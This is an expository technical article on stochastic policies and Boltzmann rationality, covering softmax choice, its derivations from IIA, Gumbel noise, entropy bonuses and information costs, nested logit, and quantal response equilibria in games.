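# Stochastic policies, Boltzmann rationality and entropy-regularised optimality as models of agency

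## Stochastic policies and expected utility

A stochastic policy assigns a probability to every available action in each situation an agent may face. An agent that follows one may act differently on two occasions that look exactly alike to it. Most neural networks that play games, steer robots or write text one word-piece at a time work this way. The network outputs a list of probabilities, and a random draw from them picks the action. By contrast, an agent in expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics and philosophy, takes the action with the highest expected utility. It is indifferent to choosing at random only among actions that tie for the highest.

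Several models lie between the two. The best known is Boltzmann rationality, the hypothesis that an agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value of the action). The inverse temperature, β, sets how strongly the agent's choice depends on differences in value. At β = 0 the agent picks uniformly at random, and as β grows, the probability that it picks the best action approaches 1. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) calls this the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward. Researchers also use it to train language models on human preferences and to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. The last use needs the most care, because an observer who sees only a network's action probabilities needs some theory of how they arose before concluding anything about the network's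 goals.

### Decision processes, values and utilities

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes the current state s and picks an action a, and the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state s′. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treat as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that matters for the future.

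The agent's objective is the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the process continues after the current step.

Write π(a|s) for the probability that a policy gives to action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action in each state. The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward from taking it now and following the policy afterwards, and the value of a state is the average of its Q-values under the policy:

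Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Two further quantities describe the probabilities themselves. Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one action is certain and, for three actions, peaks at log 3 ≈ 1.10 when all are equally likely. A policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has entropy 0.80. KL divergence, Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)), measures how far π departs from a second distribution ρ. It is zero only when the two are equal, and its value can change if they are swapped. If π is the policy above and ρ is uniform, the divergence is 0.30, and swapping them gives 0.32.

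Reward arrives step by step, whereas utility attaches to whole outcomes, and the word has more than one meaning. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, lists several. An engineer may simply stipulate utilities to define a task, a biologist may mean fitness, the early utilitarians meant pleasure, and many decision theorists read utility off an agent's preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made the last of these precise. They started from preferences over lotteries, meaning outcomes with known probabilities, and imposed a few conditions. In the version that Pitis uses there are four:

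- Asymmetry: an agent that strictly prefers lottery A to lottery B does not also strictly prefer B to A.
- Negative transitivity: if it does not prefer A to B, and does not prefer B to C, then it does not prefer A to C. Together with asymmetry this puts all lotteries in a single ranking, ties allowed.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.
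- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C is and for any p above zero.

An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when we can assign utilities to outcomes so that it always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. These utilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Independence is the most important of the four, because it makes a lottery's utility the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. A fair coin flip between outcomes with utilities 10 and 0 has utility 5, with nothing added for variety. In a Markov decision process, the utility of a whole history is its discounted sum of rewards.

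### Why some deterministic policy is always optimal

Suppose an agent knows its state and has three actions with Q-values 3, 2 and 0. A policy that takes them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an expected value of 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.5. Always taking the first action has a value of 3, and any policy that sometimes takes another action has a lower expected value. If the second action also had a Q-value of 3, the agent could split its probability between the first two in any proportion and still get 3, the same as if it always took either one.

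The same holds over many steps. Given the Q-values of any stochastic policy, we can move all the probability in each state onto an action with the highest Q-value. This cannot lower the value of any state, because an average never exceeds the largest number in it. Recomputing the Q-values and repeating the change until nothing improves gives a deterministic policy at least as good as every other policy from every starting state. Littman (1994) states in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic and does not change over time.

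Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, states the argument in a form that also shows where to look for exceptions. A way of valuing policies is convex if a mixture of policies is never worth more than the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. Expected utility is linear and therefore convex, so no mixture is better than the best policy in it. Anyone who wants to show that randomising is strictly better has to find a case in which the value of the agent's options is not convex.

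Optimal behaviour can also change abruptly. If the second action's value rises from 2.99 to 3.01, its probability under the optimal policy goes from 0 to 1. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give this lack of smoothness as one reason for working with softened versions of the problem. A network that outputs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 does not behave this way, so either it is not maximising these values or the argument does not apply to its situation.

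### Hidden states and opponents

The argument assumed that the agent can tell which state it is in. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed how important this assumption is, using an example with two actions and two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the agent where it was. The action that gives R is different in each state.

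Suppose R = 1 and γ = 0.9. An agent that could see the state would get 1 on every step, for a total of 10. An agent without memory that always takes the same action gets at best a reward of 1 on the first step and −1 on every later step, for a total of 1 − 9 = −8. At worst, it starts in the other state and gets −10. An agent that chooses its action by flipping a fair coin at every step has an expected total of 0, which is far better than either deterministic policy.

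The agent has to flip the coin again at every step. If it flips once at the start and then sticks to the chosen action, it gets the average of −8 and −10, so mixing whole deterministic policies does not help. Randomising at each step helps because the agent has to use the same probability in two places. If it takes the first action with probability p, its long-run average reward per step is −(2p − 1)², which is −1 at either extreme and peaks at 0 when p = 1/2. This function is non-convex, as Icard's condition requires. An agent with memory could do better still by alternating the two actions, which gets it at worst −1 + 9 = 8.

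In an example from Sutton and Barto, the best policy randomises between two actions with unequal probabilities. Three identical-looking cells lead to a goal on the right, and each step costs 1. The actions "left" and "right" work normally in the first and third cells but are swapped in the middle one. An agent that always chooses "right" moves back and forth between the first two cells forever, and one that always chooses "left" never leaves the first. Choosing "right" with probability 0.59 reaches the goal in about 11.6 steps on average. The average rises to more than 44 steps with probability 0.95 and more than 82 with probability 0.05.

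The effect does not require cells that look alike. In an example of Icard's, a driver will meet 35 stop signs at empty crossings. Skipping one carries a 0.1 chance of a fine of 20, and stopping K times costs 1.1^K in wear on the car. At a single sign, stopping is better because it costs 1.1, while skipping has an expected cost of 2. Over all 35, the best plan is to stop 32 times and skip 3, for a total expected cost of about 27.1. A driver whose only defect is being unable to remember earlier signs cannot carry out this plan, but does slightly better by skipping each sign with probability 0.1 (about 27.4) than by stopping at every one (about 28.1).

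The second standard exception is an opponent who would exploit predictability. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows a deterministic policy can beat it every time. Playing each move with probability 1/3 guarantees an average score of 0 against anyone, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Littman tested this in a small simulated soccer game, training two policies with ordinary Q-learning, which looks for deterministic policies, and two with a variant that can learn random ones. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The Q-learning policies won no games against their challengers, while the other two won 35% and 37.5%. Optimal play would guarantee 50%, and the variant's policies apparently fell short because a million steps of training were not enough.

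This exception depends on the opponent reacting to the policy, or on the agent judging its policies by the worst case. The earlier argument still applies to an agent with fixed beliefs about the opponent's next move. If it thinks the opponent will play rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each, always playing paper has an expected utility of 0.1, while the even mixture has an expected utility of 0.

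A learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find a better one, so engineers add randomness to make it explore. In principle, though, a learner with prior beliefs about the possible rewards has a best plan for exploring that needs no randomness, so exploration is not a third exception. Icard concedes that computing this plan is generally intractable, and random exploration is perhaps best seen as a substitute that takes far less computation.

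### Softmax layers and softmax rationality

A network that chooses among a fixed set of actions typically ends in one number per action. These numbers are the logits, written z(a) here. A final step, the softmax layer, turns them into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z(a)/T) / Σ exp(z(b)/T)

The sum runs over all actions b. T is the sampling temperature, which the user can set after training without touching the network. In a language model the actions are the possible next word-pieces, and this one setting can make the same model nearly deterministic or nearly uniform. For logits of 3, 2 and 0:

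| Sampling temperature | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. For example, adding 1000 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged (McGill University lecture slides, 2022).

A softmax layer can represent any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so having one does not make a network Boltzmann-rational. The layer has the same form as the Boltzmann formula, with logits in place of values, but it can produce any such policy π at T = 1 if the logits are z(a) = log π(a). For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the logits are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. Even a policy that takes the worst action most of the time can be written this way.

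Boltzmann rationality can be tested only when the values come from somewhere other than the logits, such as a reward function that the designer wrote or measured win rates for each move in a game. The log of the odds between two actions, divided by the difference in their values, should then give the same β for every pair. For the 0.7/0.2/0.1 policy and values of 3, 2 and 0, the first pair gives log(0.7/0.2)/1 = 1.25 and the second gives log(0.2/0.1)/2 = 0.35. No single β fits, so the policy is not Boltzmann-rational with respect to those values, although it is a softmax of its own logits. The policy in the middle row of the table passes, with β = 1 for both pairs. The test needs more than one choice between two actions, because some β always fits a single such choice if the better action is more likely.

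Logits may not track values in networks trained by reward. Sutton and Barto distinguish a softmax over estimated action values from a softmax over learned preferences, which training adjusts in whatever direction raises the reward. Estimated values settle near the true ones, so the gaps between them stay finite and the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1 unless the temperature is lowered. But if the best policy is deterministic, training keeps raising the preference for the best action above the rest, as far as the network's form permits. If one network has a logit gap of 5 and another has a gap of 2, the larger gap may therefore reflect longer training rather than a larger difference in value.

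The problem remains when we consider many steps instead of one. Cao and colleagues proved that for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and for any values assigned to the states, some reward function makes that policy exactly optimal for an agent that also earns a bonus for entropy.

### What the randomness might be

Even when the values are independent and a single β fits, the probabilities do not determine what kind of agent produced them. An agent that picks the best of three actions 70.5% of the time may know which action is best but sometimes choose another by mistake. Finding the best action every time may take more deliberation than it is worth. The agent may also respond deterministically to something the observer did not record, so that its choices only appear random. It may pursue one goal on most occasions and other goals on the rest, each without noise. Finally,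 it may randomise deliberately, to avoid being exploited, to explore, or to make up for missing memory.

The softmax formula does not distinguish between these readings, and Pitis collects derivations of it from noisy values, from information costs and from limited attention. The readings do predict different behaviour when circumstances change. If choices are random because deliberation takes effort, they should become less random as the stakes rise, whereas an agent that deliberately randomises in rock-paper-scissors should keep playing each move a third of the time however much money is at stake. Better records would reduce the randomness that comes from the observer's ignorance, but not the randomness that comes from the agent's mistakes. A mixture of goals might produce runs of choices that serve the same goal, which independent errors would not.

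## The softmax choice rule and the assumptions that lead to it

The softmax choice rule is the formula behind Boltzmann rationality. Written out in full, it gives each available action the probability

π(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

This is the softmax layer's formula with βQ(a) in place of z(a)/T. Q-values of 3, 2 and 0 therefore give the same probabilities as logits of 3, 2 and 0 did, which are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 at β = 1, and about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002 at β = 2.

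The ratio of two actions' probabilities, or the odds between them, is exp(β(Q(a) − Q(b))). At β = 1, each extra unit of value multiplies the odds by about 2.72, regardless of how high the values are or what other actions are available. Many other formulas also favour better actions, so the exponential needs a justification. Theorists have derived it from a condition on odds, noise in the agent's valuations, a bonus for entropy, and a penalty for using information.

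### Odds that ignore the other options

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. This is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If someone picks coffee over tea with odds of 3 to 1 when those are the only drinks, IIA requires the same odds when milk is also available, although the probabilities of picking coffee and tea may both fall. IIA is separate from the Independence axiom of expected-utility theory, which concerns lotteries.

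Luce proved that nonzero choice probabilities satisfy IIA exactly when every option has a fixed positive score and its probability is its score divided by the total score of the available options. One way to find the scores is to give one option a score of 1 and each other option its odds of being chosen over that one. IIA does not connect the scores to values, so a policy could satisfy it while favouring the worst action.

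Pitis makes the connection by requiring the odds to depend only on the difference in Q-values, through a single function ψ that is the same for every pair: π(a)/π(b) = ψ(Q(a) − Q(b)). Differences are the natural choice because utilities have no fixed zero. Now take three actions a, b and c. The odds of a against c equal the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c. If a is worth x more than b, and b is worth y more than c, then a is worth x + y more than c, and so

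ψ(x)ψ(y) = ψ(x + y)

If a difference of 1 gives odds of 3, then differences of 2, 3 and 1/2 must give odds of 9, 27 and the square root of 3. Pitis also requires better actions to have higher probabilities, so ψ must be increasing. An increasing ψ cannot vary erratically between these points, so it must have the form ψ(x) = exp(βx) with β above zero. The argument does not determine β, which is meaningful only relative to the scale of the values.

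With two actions the argument fails, because the only remaining constraint is ψ(x)ψ(−x) = 1. A difference of 1 could then give odds of 3 and a difference of 2 odds of 4. People who give feedback on language models usually compare two replies at a time, and as Pitis notes, IIA does not imply the softmax form in that setting.

### Noise in the valuations

In a random utility model, an agent values each option at its true value plus a random draw and takes the option with the highest total. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced the idea in 1927, using Gaussian noise. Softmax choice results if the noise instead has a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that a draw is at most x is exp(−exp(−x)).

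Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof due to Holman and Marley. Suppose β = 1. If X is a Gumbel draw, exp(−X) is distributed like the waiting time for a random event that happens once a minute on average. The action with the highest Q(a) + X(a) is the one with the lowest exp(−X(a))/exp(Q(a)), which is distributed like the waiting time for an event that happens exp(Q(a)) times a minute on average. The chosen action is therefore the one whose event happens first, and the events are independent. For our three actions the rates are 20.1, 7.4 and 1 per minute, and the chance that an event happens first is its rate divided by the total rate. For other values of β, the noise must be multiplied by 1/β, which makes its standard deviation about 1.28/β.

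Yellott proved the converse. Suppose the noise is independent across options and has the same distribution for each. If the agent's choices among three options, and among each pair of them, satisfy IIA whatever the options' values, then the noise must be Gumbel. Choices between pairs are not enough to establish this, because they depend only on the difference between two draws, and some quite different distributions produce the same distribution of differences. Independence is also essential, because adding the same random amount to every option never changes which total is highest. Without independence, no choice data could identify the noise distribution.

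Yellott also derived Gumbel noise from a condition weaker than IIA. The condition, which seems reasonable, is that someone choosing among coffee, tea and milk should be just as likely to choose coffee from k identical servings of each drink as from one serving of each. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every k. The highest of k Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw plus log k, so all three drinks gain the same amount and the choice probabilities don't change. The highest of k Gaussian draws varies less as k grows, so the best drink is chosen more often when there are more servings.

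The weak point is the assumption that the noise is Gumbel. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, see no clear economic or psychological reason for it. Gumbel distributions do arise as the limit of the maximum of many independent draws, and Pitis suggests that a learner which repeatedly maximises over noisy value estimates may end up with roughly Gumbel errors. But to make that argument exact over many steps, one would have to justify the noise and how it spreads from one step to the next, and nobody has done so.

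Choices between pairs will rarely distinguish the Gaussian model from the softmax model. Luce tabulated both models' predictions for pairs and found them virtually identical. The predictions generally differ by less than one percentage point, so an experimenter would need thousands of observations of each pair to tell the models apart. According to *Revisiting the connection between the Luce’s choice rule and signal detection theory*, researchers seem to choose between them more by the tradition of their field than for theoretical or empirical reasons.

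### A bonus for entropy

An agent may also randomise deliberately because it gains something from keeping its behaviour spread out. Suppose it maximises its expected value plus an entropy bonus:

Σ π(a)Q(a) + (1/β) H(π)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help. This means that Q(a) − (1/β) log π(a) must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives log π(a) = βQ(a) + a constant, which is the softmax rule. For values of 3, 2 and 0 and β = 1, the totals for four policies are:

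| Policy | Expected value | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Uniform | 1.67 | 1.10 | 2.77 |
| 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | 2.50 | 0.80 | 3.30 |
| Softmax | 2.64 | 0.71 | 3.35 |

Any other policy falls short of the softmax total by exactly 1/β times its KL divergence from the softmax policy. The policy in the third row is close to softmax, so it falls short by only 0.05.

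The same policy also has the highest entropy of any policy with its expected value. Another policy with an expected value of 2.64 but more entropy would have a total above 3.35, which is the maximum. If we instead fix the expected value first and then maximise entropy, that value determines β. An expected value of 2.64 gives β = 1, and one of 2.87 gives β = 2. The physicist Edwin Jaynes used this reasoning in 1957 to derive the Boltzmann distribution of statistical mechanics, with energies in place of values.

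Jaynes's version can also describe an observer's beliefs about an agent. An observer who knows only the agent's average reward might use the highest-entropy policy with that average as the guess that assumes the least about what the agent does. The probabilities then express the observer's ignorance, so the agent itself could be deterministic.

The derivation assumes that the bonus is Shannon entropy, and other bonuses give other rules. In economics, Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) considered bonuses that are a sum of separate terms, one for each action's probability. Pitis reports that Shannon entropy is the only bonus in this class whose choice rule satisfies IIA. Anyone who picks entropy for mathematical convenience therefore also assumes IIA.

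### Paying for information

Ortega and Braun, in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, start from an agent with an initial policy P0, which describes what it would do without deliberating. Moving to another policy takes effort, and they measure the effort by the KL divergence from P0. The agent maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − (1/β) Σ π(a) log(π(a)/P0(a))

and the solution is π(a) ∝ P0(a) exp(βQ(a)). When effort is very cheap (β is large) the agent takes the best action, and when effort is very expensive it stays with P0. If P0 is uniform, the divergence is a constant minus the entropy, so the problem is the same as with an entropy bonus and the solution is plain softmax.

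Otherwise the initial policy affects the final choice probabilities. Suppose the agent would take our three actions with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80% without deliberating. At β = 1 it takes them 56.6%, 20.8% and 22.6% of the time after deliberating. The third action is now more likely than the second, although it is worth 2 less. An observer who assumed plain softmax would wrongly infer that the third action is worth more than the second.

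The justification for this measure of effort comes from physics. Processing information means changing the state of a physical system, which takes work, and Ortega and Braun treat this work as a proxy for the effort of deciding. They leave open how it relates to the time and memory that a computation needs, which are the usual measures in computer science. An agent whose effort in finding the best action is not given by KL divergence would in general follow a different rule.

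In Matějka and McKay's model, the agent does not know what its options are worth, but before choosing it can ask any questions it likes, in any detail. The model deducts from its payoff an amount proportional to the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it has to ask. The agent then takes the option that looks best given the answers, so its choices are random only because its information is imperfect.

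The derivation has three steps. First, it is wasteful to distinguish between two findings that lead to the same choice, so under the best plan each option goes with a single set of beliefs. The information that the agent buys is then simply the information that its choice carries about the state of the world. Second, this quantity equals the average KL divergence between the agent's choice probabilities in a given state and its choice probabilities averaged over all states. Call the averages P0(a). In each state the agent therefore faces Ortega and Braun's problem, and with v(a) for the true value of option a in that state, the solution is

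π(a) = P0(a) exp(βv(a)) / Σ P0(b) exp(βv(b))

where 1/β is the price of information. Third, P0 is no longer given from outside. It has to agree with how often the agent actually chooses each option across all states, and the agent's prior beliefs determine it. Options that looked good beforehand get a large weight, and some options may get a weight of zero.

If nothing distinguishes the options in advance, the weights are equal and the rule reduces to plain softmax, whatever else the agent believes. Matějka and McKay also characterise their formula by two conditions on observable choices. First, changing what one option yields must not affect the odds between two others. Second, if two options yield the same thing, the odds between them must not depend on what that thing is. If the agent sometimes takes at least three of the options, its choices satisfy both conditions exactly when some set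 of weights and values fits the formula. Both conditions are weakened forms of IIA, for a fixed menu and fixed prior beliefs.

### What other rules do when an option is added

Several popular rules for random choice violate IIA. Suppose an agent has two options worth 3 and 2, and then gets a third one worth 2.5:

| Rule | Odds of the best against the worst, two options | The same odds, three options |
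|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 19 | 28 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Sparsemax, β = 1 | 3 | 7 |

An ε-greedy agent takes the best option with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly from all of them. With ε = 0.1 and two options, it picks the worse one with probability 0.05, which is half of ε. If a third option is added that is not the best, this probability falls to a third of ε, so the odds of picking the better of the original two over the worse rise. If the new option is better than both, those odds fall to 1, because the agent picks every option except the best with equal probability.

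With Gaussian noise (the probit model), the odds shift much less. An option needs a higher draw to beat two rivals than to beat one. In a Gaussian distribution, high draws become rare at an accelerating rate, which hurts the weaker option more. The upper tail of a Gumbel distribution falls off exponentially, at a steady rate.

Sparsemax replaces the entropy bonus with (1/β)(1 − Σ π(a)²) and can give poor actions a probability of exactly zero. If the new option is worth 3 instead of 2.5, the option worth 2 gets probability zero, so its odds against the others fall to zero. This bonus and Shannon entropy are both Tsallis entropies. Pitis compared members of this family by fixing two actions at values of 1 and 0 and drawing the values of the other actions at random 500 times. The odds between the first two actions stayed the same across all draws only with Shannon entropy.

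Unlike softmax, Thompson sampling, a common method of exploration, can change the odds between two options when a third is added. The agent draws one possible value for each option from its beliefs about what that option is worth, then takes the option with the highest draw. In an example from Pitis, option a is equally likely to be worth 2 or 5, and option b is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. Option a has the higher value in three of the four equally likely combinations, so the odds of choosing a over b are 3 to 1. If a third option is certainly worth 3, the agent takes it when the draws are 2 for a and 0 for b, where it would previously have taken a. That leaves two combinations for a and one for b, so the odds fall to 2 to 1.

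Rational inattention can even produce behaviour that no random utility model allows, because in those models adding an option never raises the probability of an existing one. Matějka and McKay describe an agent that can take a safe option worth 1/2 or a risky one worth 1 in an unlikely state of the world and 0 otherwise. Learning the state isn't worth the attention it takes, so the agent always takes the safe option. Adding a third option, which brings a large gain in the likely state and an equally large loss in the unlikely one, makes it worthwhile to investigate. When the agent finds evidence for the unlikely state, it may now take the risky option, so the probability of that option rises from zero.

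None of these rules is irrational for that reason alone. An agent that explores by Thompson sampling has good reason to let the odds shift. IIA is attractive in practice, as Pitis stresses, because engineers can add or remove actions without recalibrating the relative preferences among the rest.

### Near-duplicate options

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out a case in which IIA gives absurd results. His example used recordings of a Debussy quartet and of a Beethoven symphony under two different conductors, but a version with buses is better known. A traveller is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. IIA requires the odds between the train and the red bus to stay at 1, and the blue bus is worth the same as the red one, so each option now has a probability of 1/3. A more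 sensible result would be 1/2 for the train and 1/4 for each bus.

The problem is much larger for language models, since they can word almost any reply in many ways. Pitis considers eleven candidate replies of equal value, ten of which paraphrase each other. Softmax choice gives the ten paraphrases together 10/11 of the probability, about 91%, at any β. At β = 1, the distinct reply's value would have to exceed each paraphrase's by log 10 ≈ 2.3 for softmax to select it half the time.

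An observer can make the same mistake in reverse. Suppose a network divides its probability equally between the two meanings, so that the one distinct reply gets 50% and each of the ten paraphrases gets 5%. An observer who treats the eleven replies as separate actions and assumes softmax with β = 1 will infer that the distinct reply is worth 2.3 more than each paraphrase. But the network may be indifferent between the two meanings, and the apparent preference comes from how the observer counted the actions.

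Copies also count separately in a model of human preferences that is widely used to align language models. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) gives its formula for a user comparing two sets of replies. Each reply, including every copy of a repeated one, adds the exponential of its reward to its set's total. Ten copies of one reply therefore beat a single reply of equal reward with probability 10/11, although the copies offer the user nothing more than one would. Xu and colleagues (2023), cited by Pitis, found that reward models trained under IIA systematically misrank replies when one category contains many near-duplicates.

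Duplicating options causes a problem only when some are duplicated more than others. Ten servings each of coffee, tea and milk give the same result as one of each, and ten paraphrases of each reply would restore the even split. In a random utility model, the assumption of independent noise fails, as *Chapter 8 Nested Logit Model* explains. A traveller who happens to feel like taking a bus today values both buses more, but the softmax rule draws noise separately for each bus, giving each its own chance to have the highest value. With an entropy bonus, the agent is rewarded for spreading its choices over paraphrases, even though they mean the same thing.

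The agent in Matějka and McKay's model avoids the problem if it knows beforehand that two options have the same value. It treats them as a single option, so adding a duplicate doesn't change the probabilities of the other options. Partial similarity also affects the agent's choices. Suppose each bus is equally likely to be fast, with a value of 1, or slow, with a value of 0, while the train is certainly worth 1/2. If both buses always have the same speed, the agent takes a bus half the time. If exactly one bus is fast each time, the agent only investigates which one and never takes the train.

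### Nested logit and its cost

The standard fix within the softmax family is the nested logit model, which economists developed in the 1970s to predict how people travel. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021) describe it as the most widely applied generalisation of softmax choice. An analyst sorts similar options into groups called nests. The agent chooses a nest by one softmax rule and then an option within it by another.

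In the form that Pitis gives, choice within nest k is softmax with its own inverse temperature β_k. The value of the nest as a whole is

I_k = (1/β_k) log Σ exp(β_k Q(a))

where the sum covers the options in the nest, and the agent picks nest k with probability proportional to exp(μI_k). The quantity I_k exceeds the value of the best option in the nest by an amount that reflects the benefit of having several to choose from. The number μ controls how sharply the agent chooses between nests, and if μ equals β_k for every nest, the model reduces to ordinary softmax.

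If the ten paraphrases are in one nest, the distinct reply is in another, and every reply is worth q, then the paraphrases' nest is worth q + log(10)/β_k and the other is worth q. The odds in favour of the paraphrases' nest are then 10 to the power of μ/β_k. When μ/β_k is 1, the paraphrases get 91% of the probability, as before. They get 76% when the ratio is 0.5 and 56% when it is 0.1, and their share approaches 50% as the ratio approaches zero. IIA still holds between options in the same nest, but in general not between options in different nests, as *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* points out. Adding another paraphrase now takes probability mainly from the existing paraphrases.

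Nested logit requires someone to choose the nests. This is manageable when the options are a car, a train and two buses. But a language model may have an enormous number of possible replies, and one reply can resemble a second in content and a third in tone. Nested logit puts each option in exactly one nest. An extension called cross-nested logit lets an option belong to several, but it has more parameters to estimate. According to Pitis, training language models on human preferences with either version remains an open direction for research.

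The extra freedom also means that an observer can conclude less from a good fit. Ordinary softmax with known values has one adjustable parameter, so a good fit over many choices is informative. If the observer can choose the nests and a separate β_k for each one after seeing the data, the model will fit many more patterns of behaviour, including some that have little to do with the values. The observer therefore needs to justify the nests independently of the choices they are supposed to explain.

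### Why the derivations agree

Pitis lists ten earlier derivations of softmax choice or motivations for it, from fields as different as econometrics and online learning, and takes the agreement among these independent arguments as evidence that the formula is structurally important. That is reasonable as a claim about mathematics, but it does not make each derivation a separate reason to expect softmax choice from a real agent.

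The derivations of the softmax rule are not fully independent of one another, because several involve the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the odds between two options do not depend on which others are available. Luce assumed IIA outright. Gumbel noise is equivalent to IIA among models with independent, identically distributed noise and at least three options, and Shannon entropy is the bonus in its class that yields IIA. Ortega and Braun's problem reduces to the entropy problem when the initial policy is uniform. If a network's odds between two actions shift when a third becomes available, all of these accounts of plain softmax choice fail for that network. Rational inattention is a partial exception, since it lets the weights change with the menu. Some other motivations, such as robustness, do not single out softmax because they also support other bonuses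 for randomness.

Each derivation depends on a condition, and none shows that training produces a network that meets it. Pitis presents IIA as a principle for designing agents, whereas Luce wanted to describe how people choose. Whether a particular network satisfies IIA is an empirical question. Pitis proposes testing this by fixing two actions and checking whether their log-odds change when other actions are added or removed.

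A neural network will always pass this test if the experimenter only deletes one action's logit and renormalises the remaining probabilities. The other actions' logits have not changed, so the odds between those actions stay the same. For the test to be informative, the experimenter has to change the situation itself, for example by blocking a move in a game, and let the network recompute all its logits.

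## Quantal response: noisy choosers in games

In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do. If they also choose noisily, each player's action probabilities depend on everyone else's. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) deals with this circularity by requiring the probabilities to be consistent with one another. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds noisily to the expected payoffs that result from the other players' actual probabilities. The noise can take many forms, but most applications use softmax, which game theorists call the logit form.

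Player i then takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βU_i(a)), where U_i(a) is the player's expected payoff from that action, given how the others play. (Game theorists usually write λ for β.) U_i depends on the others' probabilities, which depend on player i's, so all the probabilities must be solved for together. An equilibrium is a fixed point, a set of probabilities that the formula maps back to itself.

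McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists. They also proved that as the noise shrinks to zero, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Players in this model make errors when they choose, but each correctly anticipates how often the others take each action.

### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

Two players, Row and Column, each choose heads or tails. Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch, but Row's prize for matching on heads is much larger. Each cell lists Row's payoff and then Column's:

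| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row: tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let p be the probability that Row plays heads and q the probability that Column does. Row expects 9q from heads and 1 − q from tails, while Column expects 1 − p from heads and p from tails. In the Nash equilibrium both players must be indifferent, since a player who strictly preferred one side would always play it and the other could exploit that. Row is indifferent when q = 0.1, and Column when p = 0.5. Row's large prize therefore affects only Column's behaviour. If the prize rose from 9 to 99, Row would still play heads half the time, but Column would play heads only 1% of the time instead of 10%.

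In the logit equilibrium, Row's odds of playing heads are exp(β(10q − 1)) and Column's are exp(β(1 − 2p)). The Nash probabilities are not a fixed point, because Column's two actions are equally good when p = 0.5, so Column plays heads half the time, not a tenth of the time. With β = 1, Row responds to q = 0.5 by playing heads with probability 0.98, because heads is worth 4 more than tails. Column then lowers q to 0.28, Row lowers p to 0.85, and further adjustments settle at p ≈ 0.89 and q ≈ 0.31. At that point heads is worth about 2.8 to Row and tails about 0.7, so Row's odds of playing heads are 8.4 to 1. Tails is worth 0.89 to Column and heads 0.11, so Column's odds of playing tails are 2.2 to 1.

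Row's prize now affects Row's own behaviour because Column does not fully exploit Row's lean towards heads. Column never gains more than 1 by choosing the better side, so at β = 1 Column still plays heads at least 27% of the time. Heads is therefore worth at least 1.7 more to Row than tails. A perfectly rational Column would respond to p = 0.89 by playing tails every time, and Row would then have to stop favouring heads.

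| β | Row plays heads | Column plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
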